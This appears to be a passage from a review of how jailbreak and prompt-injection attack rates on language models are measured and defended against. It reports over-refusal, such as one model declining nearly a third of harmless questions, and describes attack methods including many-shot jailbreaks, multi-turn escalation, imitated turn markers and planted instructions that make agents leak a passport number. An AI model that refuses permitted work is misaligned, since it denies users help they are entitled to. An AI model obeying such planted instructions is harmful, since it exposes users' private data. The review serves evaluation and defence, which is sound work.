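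In another experiment, the researchers added strict safety rules to Gemini 2.5 Flash's instructions, and attack success rose from 76 to 83 percent. Three earlier runs without the rules had all given rates between 75 and 77 percent, so the rules evidently didn't help, though one run with them isn't enough to show that they made the agent less safe. The paper suggests that the rules lost influence as the context grew. They were also general, telling the agent to refuse harmful requests, whereas the paragraph that helped Gemini 2.5 Pro in the other benchmark told it which part of a document to trust.

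For an agent in real use, the most informative result is the share of complete attacks that reach a forbidden outcome, such as deleting a record or sending money. The tester can check the environment directly to see whether the record still exists or the money has moved. A judge that reads only the agent's replies could be wrong if the agent agrees to a harmful step but fails to carry it out, or refuses after a tool has already acted.

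## Judging what a measured attack rate shows

Suppose a company announces that none of 300 attacks on its model succeeded. The model may be very hard to manipulate, but a small test, a weak attacker or a judge that misses harmful replies can produce the same result. A reader can check each of these explanations, mostly with short calculations and facts the company's testers already have.

### The highest rate a clean result leaves open

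If each attack succeeds with probability *p* and the attacks are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a true success rate of 1 percent, 300 attacks would all fail about 5 percent of the time, because 0.99^300 is 0.049. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which a clean result has exactly a 5 percent chance:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 300 attacks this gives a bound of 0.99 percent. The bound is roughly 3/*n*, so lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 attacks. The company's result is consistent with a model that never fails and with one that fails once in a hundred attacks. If attackers made a million comparable attempts a month, the second model would fail about 10,000 times.

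Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how far a clean result should change someone's belief about a model. The framework compares an unacceptable success rate *u* with a safer rate *s*, which Kaur usually sets at half of *u*. A clean result multiplies the odds in favour of the unacceptable rate by

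[(1 − *u*) / (1 − *s*)]^*n*

When every attack in a test fails, a result from a given number of prompts gives less information about rarer harms. AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If none of them produces harmful output, the odds that the true attack success rate is 1 percent rather than 0.5 percent fall to about a fourteenth of what they were. The odds that it is 0.1 percent rather than 0.05 percent fall only to 0.77 of what they were, so the same result hardly changes them.

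Kaur turns this into a table of how many independent tests, all without a success, each kind of claim needs.

| Claim | *u* = 1% | *u* = 0.1% | *u* = 0.01% | *u* = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is below a stated upper bound | Any number | Any number | Any number | Any number |
| The odds have shifted twofold towards the safer rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with rate *u* would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
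| The odds have shifted tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds have shifted a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight published test sets that Kaur reviews has 2,100 items. That is enough for every claim in the first column, but only for the first two claims at 0.1 percent and only for an upper bound at lower rates. Kaur assumes that nobody can run more than 100,000 tests, and within that limit a clean result cannot produce even a twofold shift at 0.001 percent. For harms that rare, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence rather than larger benchmarks.

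The right row depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the two rates seem equally likely beforehand, the tests have to shift the odds a hundredfold. At 1 percent, that takes 915 tests. Someone who initially thinks the unacceptable rate is four times as likely as the safer one would need about 1,190. The mathematics can't determine the relative harm of the two mistakes or the starting odds, so a report should state both judgements.

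Each column is better read as a rate the tester wants to rule out. Kaur sometimes writes as if the tester knew a category's true rate in advance, but the test is meant to find that rate. The number of tests needed also depends on the safer rate used for comparison, which in the table is half the column's rate. Shifting the odds tenfold between 1 percent and 0.5 percent takes 458 tests. It takes about 230 between 1 percent and almost zero, and about 2,300 between 1 percent and 0.9 percent.

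Kaur concludes that, with 520 tests and a rate of 1 percent, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. This conclusion needs care because the comparison is between failure rates of 1 percent and 0.5 percent, and both results favour the lower one. A model that fails 1 percent of the time should fail about five times in 520 tests, so seeing only one failure shifts the odds nearly sevenfold towards 0.5 percent. A single failure also proves that the model can produce the forbidden output, and if that output is dangerous enough, this matters more than which rate is closer to the truth.

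### Attacks that are not separate tests

The calculations so far count every attack as an independent test, but benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others. Statisticians estimate the loss of information with a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

*m* is the average number of prompts in a family, and *ρ* measures how closely results within a family agree, from 0 for no relation to 1 for identical results. If the company's 300 attacks came in families of 25 and *ρ* were 0.1, the design effect would be 3.4. The attacks would carry about as much information as 88 independent ones, and the upper bound would rise from 1 percent to roughly 3 percent. This is only a rough guide, and Kaur recommends a statistical model of the dependence for any formal bound.

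Attempts depend on each other more when the attacker adapts. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each written in response to the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial requires a different tester starting from nothing, or an attacking program restarted with a new random seed. In the benchmark by Jain and colleagues, for example, the unit is the battle, so 945 battles of up to 15 rounds provide at most 945 trials. A developer who reports "10,000 attack attempts" may have run only a few dozen trials.

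Some attacks would have failed anyway, and these reveal nothing about a defence. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, reanalysed published records of agents that had met planted instructions. Under each of four protective policies, such as asking the user for confirmation or denying network access, the records show no successful attacks in 130 episodes. Taken at face value, that gives an upper bound of 2.8 percent. After the researchers matched these episodes with comparable ones that had no protective policy, only 10 were informative, and the bound rose to 30.8 percent. (Both figures come from two-sided intervals, which give slightly higher limits than the formula above.)

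The records also contain no sign that software blocked any action, so the models may simply have declined. To credit a defence with a clean result, a tester needs to run the same attacks with the defence switched off and show that they succeed.

### Repeated attempts and the spread across requests

The earlier figure of 63 percent after 100 attempts applies when every request has the same 1 percent chance of success on each attempt. The table compares three invented cases in which the average chance is also 1 percent.

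| How vulnerability is spread | Broken after 1 attempt | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 1% chance | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| Half have a 2% chance, the rest none | 1% | 9.1% | 43.4% |
| 5% have a 20% chance, the rest none | 1% | 4.5% | 5.0% |

In the last case, the attacker soon succeeds on nearly all the vulnerable requests, and further attempts add almost nothing. Using the average in the formula would give a success rate of 63 percent of requests, but only about 5 percent are vulnerable. For each of those, ten attempts have an 89 percent chance of at least one success. If the vulnerable requests all concern one dangerous subject, the model is close to unprotected on it, and the developer knows where to concentrate training. If every request has the same small chance of succeeding, there is no single weak subject to fix, and a limit on attempts may help more.

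The spread also affects how often a test misses the problem. Suppose the company made its 300 attacks by trying 30 requests ten times each. If every request had a 1 percent chance of success per attempt, all 300 attacks would fail about 5 percent of the time. If 5 percent of requests had a 20 percent chance and the rest had none, all 300 would fail about 25 percent of the time, mainly because a sample of 30 often contains no vulnerable request. With 300 different requests tried once each, the figure would be 5 percent in both cases. Testing more requests therefore protects better against a misleading zero, while repeated attempts show how vulnerable each request is.

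With only 30 requests, the safest bound treats each request as one trial. If none of the 30 breaks within ten attempts, the upper bound on the share of requests that would is 9.5 percent. Reporting the same test as "0 of 300" attempts makes the result look far more impressive.

Published reports don't always allow this calculation. Kaur cites Anthropic's figures for Claude 2, an early model. Evaluators judged that four of 328 harmful prompts led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal, which gives a 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent for the share of prompts that do so. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. The rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24 percent, if one response to each of the four prompts was harmful, to 1.2 percent, if all five were.

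A useful report gives at least the shares of requests that never failed, failed once and failed repeatedly, with separate figures for subjects such as fraud, self-harm and weapons.

### Whether the attacker could have succeeded

An upper bound applies to attacks drawn at random from the same collection as those in the test, but real attackers choose what works. Kaur found that prompts in two well-known attack benchmarks resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 messages from real chatbot users. Most of those messages were ordinary requests, though, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks that would allow that comparison.

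*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that 12 published defences failed against attackers who adapted to them, most at attack success rates above 90 percent. The original evaluations had found rates near zero for most of these defences.

Kaur's framework helps explain how the earlier tests could have been so wrong. A failed attack is evidence of a strong defence only if the same attack would usually have beaten a weak one. Say that an attack campaign beats weak defences with probability *a* and strong ones with probability *b*. When a campaign fails, the odds that the defence is weak change by a factor of

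(1 − *a*) / (1 − *b*)

With invented values of 0.9 for *a* and 0.1 for *b*, one failed campaign makes a weak defence nine times less likely relative to a strong one. If *b* is 0.85, the factor is only 1.5, because an attack that beats nearly every defence fails mostly by luck. If both values are close to zero, a failure is almost no evidence either way. The older tests of these defences seem to have been close to this last case, since their attacks rarely succeeded even against defences that other attackers could beat.

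A defence paper should therefore show that its attack can succeed. The simplest way is to run the same attack, with the same budget, on a system with a known weakness and report how often it works. Without this control, readers can't tell whether a rate of zero is due to a strong defence or a weak attack. Kaur notes that developers often have suitable comparison models but seldom publish such results.

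Nasr and colleagues fault many researchers for reusing a fixed list of old attacks, and others for using a general-purpose search program with a small budget and without adjusting it to the defence. A convincing paper describes how the attacker used knowledge of the defence, how many attempts it had and what the researchers did when their first attacks failed. It should also include human attackers where possible. On a selected set of cases, human testers collectively succeeded in every case, while an automated search succeeded in 69 percent.

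A defence that failed in this study may still stop most casual attackers. The researchers used expert attackers with plenty of computing power, and tested whether each defence could be beaten, not how much effort it would take. They also chose the 12 defences to cover a range of techniques, not as a random sample, so the results don't show that all defences are worthless. The researchers warn against ranking the 12 by their results, because they tested them on different tasks.

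Adaptation doesn't always help an attacker so much. Bhatti and Vaddina used records of six prewritten attacks on five models. They let an attacker choose among the attacks based on half the repeated runs, then measured its success on the other half. The average success rates were 70.3 percent for one fixed attack, 70.2 percent when the attacker chose a single attack for all five models, and 80.6 percent when it chose separately for each model.

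The attacker that chose once for all the models had almost nothing to gain, because the fixed attack was already the most successful of the six. Results for the attacker that knew its target varied by model. Its success rate rose from 53.9 to 95.7 percent against GPT-5.4 mini and from 50.4 to 62.9 percent against GPT-5.4, but fell from 59.5 to 57.0 percent against GPT-4o. For two of the five models, it kept the fixed attack.

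Even the average gain of about 10 points is uncertain, because the attacks did not all run under the same conditions. When the researchers compared more closely matched runs, the gain shrank to between 1 and 4 points, and it did not hold under some reasonable ways of weighting those runs.

This result is compatible with the failure of the 12 defences. The attackers in *False Floors* could only choose from a short list, whereas those in the other study could write new attacks and improve them over many attempts. Both papers call their attackers adaptive, so a claim that a model "withstood an adaptive attacker" means little unless the tester says what the attacker could change, what it could see and how long it could continue.

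### What the judge counted as a success

Automated judges make two kinds of mistake, and they have opposite effects on the rate. If *t* is the true success rate, *c* the share of real successes that the judge catches and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then

measured rate = *c* × *t* + *f* × (1 − *t*)

Suppose a judge catches 80 percent of successful attacks and wrongly counts 2 percent of failed attacks as successes. If 1 percent of attacks really succeed, the measured attack rate will be about 2.8 percent, and about seven in ten of the reported successes will be false alarms. When real successes are rare, false alarms can outnumber them even if the judge seldom mislabels a failed attack, so someone should read every reported success.

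Misses are harder to correct, because nobody normally reads thousands of apparent failures. If the company's judge catches 80 percent of real successes, the upper bound after 300 clean attacks rises from 0.99 percent to about 1.2 percent (0.99 / 0.8). This correction assumes that the judge misses successes at random. If it always misses one kind, such as harmful answers in a certain language, a clean result gives no evidence about that kind, however many attacks the tester runs. People can estimate the misses by labelling a random sample of the apparent failures, with extra samples from the subjects and languages where the judge is likely to be weak.

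A judge may also favour particular models. In the records Bhatti and Vaddina examined, one model graded its own behaviour and that of four others. It recorded attack success of 26.3 percent against itself and 57.5 percent against the others. It may have been the safest model, or it may have judged itself leniently, and the records don't show which. An independent judge would have avoided this problem.

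An automated attack that searches for inputs with high scores may find text that fools the judge without getting anything harmful from the model. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand for this reason. Without such a check, a very high reported success rate for an automated attack may overstate the model's weakness.

Testers often defend a judge by showing that it agrees with another one. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, describe a benchmark that generates fresh questions to test safety, privacy and related behaviour. When they replaced the judge for the safety questions, no model moved by more than two places in the ranking, though two automated judges can agree because they make the same mistakes. In a separate check, the judge and two human annotators all agreed on 93.5 percent of 200 safety items. That is enough to rank models whose safety scores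 run from 52 to 99 percent, but not to measure an attack success rate of 1 percent, because disagreement over 6.5 percent of items could hide or create a rate that small.

Even when a judge makes no mistakes, the measured success rate can change several-fold depending on how the test defines success. Suppose a model complies with 30 of 100 dangerous requests, but an expert finds that only six of the answers would help someone cause harm. The success rate is 30 percent if the test measures willingness to comply and 6 percent if it measures useful help. A judge that looks only for a compliant tone will report 30 percent, even if the answers are confident nonsense. A non-expert may do the same on a technical subject.

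Someone estimating the danger from today's model needs the 6 percent figure, but someone choosing a training method also needs the 30 percent, because a more capable successor that complied just as often could give far more answers that work. A report should include both figures, who checked whether the answers were useful, and what source they checked them against.

### Refusals that look like robustness

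A model can score zero by refusing everything, so the company's claim also needs to include the share of harmless requests that the model still answers. Deniz and colleagues measured this share with questions that sound risky but are safe to answer. The table shows their results beside each model's share of safe responses to harmful prompts.

| Model | Safe response to harmful prompts | Answered harmless questions |
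|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 99.3% | 67.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.1% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5 | 96.9% | 92.8% |
| Claude 4.5 | 93.2% | 96.8% |
| Phi-4 | 86.7% | 89.2% |
| Grok 4 | 68.6% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 3 | 55.5% | 100.0% |

Claude 3.5 has the best score in the first column, but it refused nearly a third of the harmless questions, so its high score may come more from general caution than from skill in recognising harm. Gemini 3 answered every harmless question but gave unsafe responses to almost half of the harmful prompts.

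The researchers conclude that current training makes models more or less willing to comply overall, without teaching them to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Most of the table fits that conclusion, but GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 did better than Phi-4 on both measures, so some models separate the two kinds of request better than others.

*False Floors* contains similar evidence from older tests. Of 44 models, the one with the lowest rate of harmful output refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate. A buyer who compared the models only on attack resistance would have chosen this one.

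### Why rates from different tests cannot be ranked

Suppose one company reports an attack success rate of 0.5 percent and another reports 1 percent. Even if both used the same prompts and judge, a difference this small could easily be random. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of this size. With 520 prompts per model, the chance is 22.6 percent. Comparing two models takes far more data than showing that one of them is probably below some limit.

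If the prompts differ as well, more data won't help, because the two rates measure different things. Deniz and colleagues compared models' safety rankings on an existing leaderboard with their rankings on freshly generated prompts. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a Kendall's *τ* of −0.016, where 1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse order and about 0 means no relationship. Gemini 3 scored 93.1 percent on the leaderboard's tests and 55.5 percent on the new prompts, while Qwen3.5-27B rose from 85.6 to 99.1 percent.

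The researchers traced much of the disagreement to how the leaderboard calculated its average. Seven of its nine safety tests measured whether a model refused harmful requests, and two measured whether its output contained harmful language. A model that usually refuses produces little text for the last two tests, and its scores on them can differ greatly from those on the other seven. When the researchers used only the seven refusal tests, *τ* rose to 0.670, which means about five in six pairs of models kept their order.

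A check against a second leaderboard was less convincing. On ten models that both leaderboards covered, the second one's overall average matched the new ranking slightly better (0.600) than its refusal tests alone did (0.511), so mixing different measures evidently doesn't always ruin a ranking.

Like Jain and colleagues, Deniz and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that some models would pass and others would fail, so the new scores are not estimates of how often models fail in use either.

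An overall rate can also change with the mix of tasks, even if the model behaves identically. In the benchmark's privacy tests, GPT-5 disclosed protected information in none of the cases of one task type and in 93.4 percent of the cases of another. The overall leak rate would be 46.7 percent in a test with equal numbers of cases of each type, and 9.3 percent in a test with nine times as many of the first type.

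The model that is safest on one set of harms can be measurably less safe than others on a different set. Bhatti and Vaddina repeatedly picked the safest of 44 models on some categories of harmful request and tested it on the categories they had left out. The chosen model produced harmful output for 11.3 percent of those requests on average, whereas the best model for each left-out group produced none. The gap was only about 3 percentage points when they divided the requests at random, so that both halves covered the same subjects, which suggests that much of the original gap came from the change of subject.

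That loss was 11.3 points when a response counted as harmful if either of two automated judges flagged it, but only 1.2 points when one of those judges was used alone. Changing the judge can therefore affect the measured attack rate as much as changing the task does.

Even with the same judge and the same starting tasks, two models may face different requests, because people react to the answers they get. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) uses an invented example to show how this can reverse a ranking. A hundred people ask each of two models for help with a routine email, and both models give 90 usable drafts. Model A's drafts are mostly plain, so 80 people return with another routine request and 10 try something difficult. Model B's are mostly excellent, which encourages 80 people to try something difficult, while 10 make another routine request.

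Both models succeed on 90 percent of routine requests. On difficult ones, A succeeds 30 percent of the time and B 70 percent. In the second round, A's overall success rate is 83.3 percent and B's is 72.2 percent. B is at least as good as A on both kinds of request, but its overall rate is lower because its users made a larger share of difficult requests.

Li separates the two effects. If B had received the same second-round requests as A, it would have scored 87.8 percent, 4.4 points better than A. Moving to harder requests then lowers B's score by 15.6 points, which produces the 11.1-point deficit seen in live use. The two kinds of test must rank the models the same way if the gap on shared requests is larger than any effect the change in requests could have.

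Li's paper is theoretical and concerns ordinary users, so it doesn't show how large this effect is under attack. But the same reasoning applies to any test in which the attacker reads the model's replies. Detailed refusals may lead an attacker to try different attacks than a single standard reply would. The measured rates then show how often each model produced harmful output under the attacks it received, but not which model would handle a particular attack better.

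A company choosing between two models can test them in two ways. It can send both models the same set of attacks, drawn in equal numbers from earlier tests of each, and it can let the same attacker work on each model with the same budget. If one model does better in both tests by more than chance would explain, choosing it is fairly safe. If the results conflict, the company can check the transcripts to see whether the attacker moved on to different requests, then decide which of those requests matter for its product.

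## Defending through training and instructions

A developer whose model is too easy to manipulate can train it further or change the instructions in its prompt. Further training can correct faults in the weights, such as those left by too few training examples of refusals late in a conversation. Instructions are quicker to add, and even a company that only rents access to the model can use them. Both defences depend on how the model responds to each input, so an attacker only needs to find an input that still produces harmful output.

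### Training on attacks that take several turns

MTSA (Guo et al., 2025) and MUSE (Yan et al., 2025) generate multi-turn attacks and train the model to respond to them safely. This adds long conversations that ordinary safety data may lack.

Chen and colleagues, who also studied how many-shot attacks work, tested MTSA and MUSE on Llama 3.1 8B. Training with either method more than halved the success rate of one of their attacks, which escalates gradually over a conversation. On a standard set of harmful requests, the rate fell from 77.0 percent to 34.5 percent after MTSA and 31.0 percent after MUSE.

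Both methods also made the model somewhat less capable. Its score on school mathematics problems fell from 78.1 to 74.8 with MTSA and 75.8 with MUSE. MUSE also raised the model's refusal rate from 9 to 28 percent on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones. These figures come from a paper that proposes a rival defence, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

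### Self-play

A fixed collection of attacks teaches a model less and less as it learns to resist them. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, let the attacks improve during training. In their method, Self-RedTeam, one model plays both attacker and defender. Each round has six steps:

1. The training program picks a short request from a pool of 26,000, half of them harmful and half harmless.
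2. Playing the attacker, the model reasons privately and rewrites the request. It makes a harmful request harder to recognise, or makes a harmless one look suspicious.
3. Playing the defender, the same model sees only the rewritten request. It reasons privately and answers.
4. A separate classifier decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal.
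5. The defender gains points for a harmless answer and for refusing only harmful requests, and loses points otherwise. The attacker's points are the reverse, with a bonus for keeping the original request's intent.
6. Reinforcement learning adjusts the shared weights to make high-scoring behaviour in each role more likely, and the next round begins.

The harmless requests stop the defender from winning by refusing everything. Suppose each part of its score is worth one point. A defender that always refuses gets 2 points for each harmful request. It gets 0 for each harmless one, because it gains a point for safety but loses one for refusing needlessly. It averages 1 point, while a defender that judges every request correctly averages 2.

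Liu and colleagues also prove that a simpler version of this game has a safe Nash equilibrium, a point where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. A classifier scores each answer between −1 and 1, and a plain refusal scores 0. The defender can guarantee a score of at least 0 by always refusing, so its average score at equilibrium must be at least 0. The attacker would switch to any prompt that gave the defender a score below this average, so no prompt can lead to an answer that the classifier scores as unsafe.

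The proof doesn't show that training reaches this equilibrium, and it covers only output that the classifier flags as unsafe. The game also limits the attacker to one message. Tests with other attackers show how far the trained models are from the ideal. X-Teaming plans an attack over several turns, while PAIR and AutoDAN refine a single message.

| Model | X-Teaming, before and after | PAIR, before and after | AutoDAN, before and after |
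|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 88% → 62% | 29.7% → 14.8% | 51.8% → 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88% → 80% | 30.5% → 18.5% | 55.5% → 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76% → 66% | 21.8% → 10.8% | 17.0% → 10.5% |

Self-play helped against every attack, but the multi-turn attack still succeeded most of the time. A developer whose product is used for long conversations would need to include long conversations in the self-play.

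Letting the attacker improve seems worth the effort. On one set of disguised harmful requests, the 14-billion-parameter model failed 50.5 percent of the time after training on fixed attacks and 37.2 percent after self-play. Both kinds of training included the same ordinary conversations. On another set, made up of known jailbreaks, the two methods did equally well. Self-play also produced more varied attacks. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, 86.3 percent of its attacks used the same tactic, while in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30 percent.

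The benefit of the private reasoning in steps 2 and 3 is less certain. It could help because the model assesses a request before writing the opening words of its answer, which mostly determine whether it refuses. But for the 14-billion-parameter model, self-play without reasoning was about as safe and produced much better ordinary conversation. For Llama 3.1 8B, the version without reasoning answered only 52.8 percent of harmless requests that looked like attacks, while the full method answered 93.6 percent. That comparison seems to overstate the effect of reasoning, because the full method also included training on ordinary conversations.

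### Resisting long runs of harmful examples

Many-shot attacks use in-context learning, so a defence has to stop the model from learning a harmful pattern without stopping it from learning useful ones. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) tried to do this in Llama 3.1 8B by training the model further and changing the software around it.

The fine-tuning data consisted of about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot attacks in which the assistant misbehaved repeatedly but behaved properly in its final answer. Others were ordinary conversations, and a few were number sequences that the model had to continue, which were included to preserve its ability to learn from examples.

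The software change, called input cleaning, removes any special markers for the user's and assistant's turns from the user's text, so a false conversation looks less like a real one. An attacker can still imitate the markers in plain text, so the researchers tested that case. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the final answer appropriate after 48 bad examples (28 in the third set).

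| Test set | No defence | Input cleaning | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Insulting the user | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

Cleaning alone was enough for the harmful questions, but only fine-tuning stopped the insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that cleaning worked so well partly because a small model has trouble reading imitation markers. A more capable model might follow the false conversation anyway, in which case its defence would depend more on the training.

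They also measured how resistance changes with the number of examples. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to a harmful answer (averaged over its tokens) and *n* is the number of examples, the power law found in earlier work is roughly

−log *p* = *C* × *n*^(−*a*)

A larger *C* means that the model starts out more resistant, and a larger *a* means that each added example weakens it more. If training doubles *C* and leaves *a* at 0.5, the attacker needs four times as many examples to reach the same *p*. If the model accepts long inputs, this only delays the attacker. Anil and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised *C* without reducing *a*. Ackerman and Panickssery reduced *a* itself, and on three of their four test sets extra examples no longer helped the attacker.

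On the first set of harmful questions, resistance still declined slowly. The researchers project that attacks with these questions would start working again at around 256 examples, or about 32,000 tokens. Their tests stopped at 8,192 tokens, which they give as the model's limit, so this projection is untested. Kim and colleagues, however, tested Llama 3.1 models with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens.

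SafeEnd, the defence that Chen and colleagues propose, needs no training. It adds one fixed example, a harmful request followed by a refusal, to the end of the prompt. If harmful examples act as temporary fine-tuning during the forward pass (when the model processes the prompt with its weights fixed), a safe example should act as a training step in the opposite direction:

total shift ≈ shift from the harmful examples + shift from the safe example

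Chen and colleagues argue that a single refusal can outweigh many harmful examples because safety training has taught the model to treat very different harmful requests similarly. The refusal pushes the model strongly towards that learned response, while the harmful examples push it in less consistent directions.

SafeEnd cut the average attack success rate against Llama 3.1 8B from 76.7 to 2.8 percent across four attacks and two sets of harmful requests. Refusals of harmless XSTest requests rose only from 9.0 to 9.2 percent, and each answer took about 0.05 seconds longer. SafeEnd also worked on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose weights the researchers couldn't access.

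The explanation is less convincing than the results. In models such as Llama, a token's internal state depends only on the text before it, so an example placed after the user's request can't shift the state of the request. It can only affect what comes later, including the point where the answer begins. Position also mattered far more than a simple sum of shifts would predict. One many-shot attack succeeded 63.5 percent of the time without the safe example, 58.0 percent with it at the start, 42.5 percent with it in the middle and 4.2 percent with it at the end. The model may simply be giving more weight to the latest example.

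The attacks in these tests existed before SafeEnd, so none was designed to defeat it. Many published defences failed once Nasr and colleagues designed attacks for them, so the near-zero rates should be treated as provisional. The SafeEnd paper also reports the same undefended rate for Qwen2.5 7B, 39.5 percent, for 32 examples in one place and 256 in another, so the exact size of the improvement is unclear.

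### Google's training against planted instructions

When a model encounters a prompt injection, it should often ignore the injected instruction and continue the user's task rather than refuse. A user who asks for a summary of an email still needs the summary, even if the email contains an instruction to send private data to a stranger. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to carry on with the user's task.

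The team first generated many realistic conversations in which the model uses tools and has access to private information. Automated attackers then wrote instructions that made the model misuse that information, and another program produced thousands of variations. For each successful attack, the team generated an answer from a model that had been warned about the danger. They kept only the answers that completed the user's task and ignored the planted instruction. They then fine-tuned Gemini on these answers. They also used reinforcement learning on attacks.

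To test the result, they let three automated attackers adapt to each model. An attack succeeded if it made the model send a user's passport number through an email or calendar tool. The training included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Attacker | Tool | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | Email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Tree search | Calendar | 100% | 94.6% |
| Attacker with a critic | Email | 66.2% | 40.8% |
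| Attacker with a critic | Calendar | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Search over random tokens | Email | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Search over random tokens | Calendar | 98.6% | 0% |

The average success rate fell from about 89 to 42 percent. The training almost eliminated attacks using strings of random tokens, but attacks in ordinary language still often worked, especially through the tool that was new to the model. The two models also differ in other ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the training. Shi and colleagues think that Gemini 2.5's greater capability may have made it easier to attack in ordinary language, because it follows instructions better.

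The team says that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had relied on a static test alone. In that test of 1,799 prompts, attacks designed for Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92 percent of the time against that model and 18 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5.

In the scenario where the two can be compared, one added instruction reduced attacks more than the training did. The team placed a warning not to reveal private information after the retrieved text. In the calendar scenario, this cut the tree search's success rate against Gemini 2.0 from 100 to 10.8 percent, and Gemini 2.5's failure rate from 94.6 to 6.2 percent. An explanation of prompt injection with examples, placed before the retrieved text, helped much less, which fits the finding that SafeEnd works best at the end of a prompt.

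The warning has an obvious drawback, because users sometimes want an assistant to share private information, for example by sending a passport number to a travel agent. It also names the exact harm being tested, so there is no reason to expect it to stop a planted instruction to make a payment or delete a file.

The evidence that the training itself left the model just as useful is fairly weak. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1392 on a public leaderboard where users vote on answers, about level with other leading models. A stronger check would compare how the same model performs on tasks that involve tools with and without the training. Both Gemini models are now old, so the figures are more useful for judging the method than for judging Google's current products.

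### Ranking instructions by their source

Gemini's training teaches a narrow version of the more general rule that an instruction's authority should depend on its source. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) defines five levels: the platform's rules, the developer's system prompt, settings for a particular user, the user's message, and data from documents or tools. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher level, and when they are compatible, it should follow both. The model has to learn the right order for each of the ten possible pairs of levels.

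Training needs examples where the user and system prompts agree as well as examples where they conflict, or the model could learn to ignore users. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025), another model rewrites half of the user prompts so that they conflict with the system prompt. The model being trained has to reason about how the two prompts relate, reject the conflicting parts of the user prompt and help with the rest.

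*HIPO* (2026) treats the same problem as a balance between two scores. One judge looks only at whether the answer obeys the system prompt, and another looks only at how well it serves the user. If *J*user and *J*sys are the average scores, training tries to

maximise *J*user, while keeping *J*sys above a threshold *τ*

This makes the trade-off explicit, since a developer can raise *τ* for a bank and lower it for a writing assistant. But because the constraint is on an average, a model could obey the system prompt nearly all the time and still fail on the inputs an attacker would look for.

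Ranking instructions also helps only when they conflict. The operators behind GTG-1002 lied in their user messages, and if the system prompt didn't cover their kind of request, the model would have had no higher-ranked instruction to follow instead. A model could also follow every level in the right order and still accept a forged reviewer's score as genuine. Ranking is best suited to defending against planted instructions, which are meant to give a document a user's authority.

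### Checking each action against the user's task

A model can learn to ignore the kinds of planted instruction it saw in training without learning to ignore planted instructions in general. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in seven existing defences, including added reminders, filters and MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to give less weight to instructions in tool outputs.

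For each defence, they recorded the success rates of the most effective fixed attack and the most effective adaptive attack. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7 percent for fixed attacks and 41.8 percent for adaptive ones. Against three defences, including MetaSecAlign, fixed attacks succeeded only 3 to 4 percent of the time on average, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50 percent of the time.

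The adaptive tests used only 40 cases, so 50 percent means 20 successful attacks, while the fixed attacks covered 420 cases. The researchers also chose the 40 cases because the undefended model was already vulnerable in them. Some of the increase may therefore come from using cases that are harder to defend rather than from adaptation. Running the fixed attacks on the same 40 cases would separate the two effects.

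He and colleagues argue that these defences all check whether a piece of text looks or behaves like an attack, and an attacker can keep changing the text. Because the user's task doesn't change, their defence, RETA, trains the model to reason before each action about whether the action follows from that task. Jain and colleagues' paragraph on trusting the original material used a similar idea, but RETA builds the check into training.

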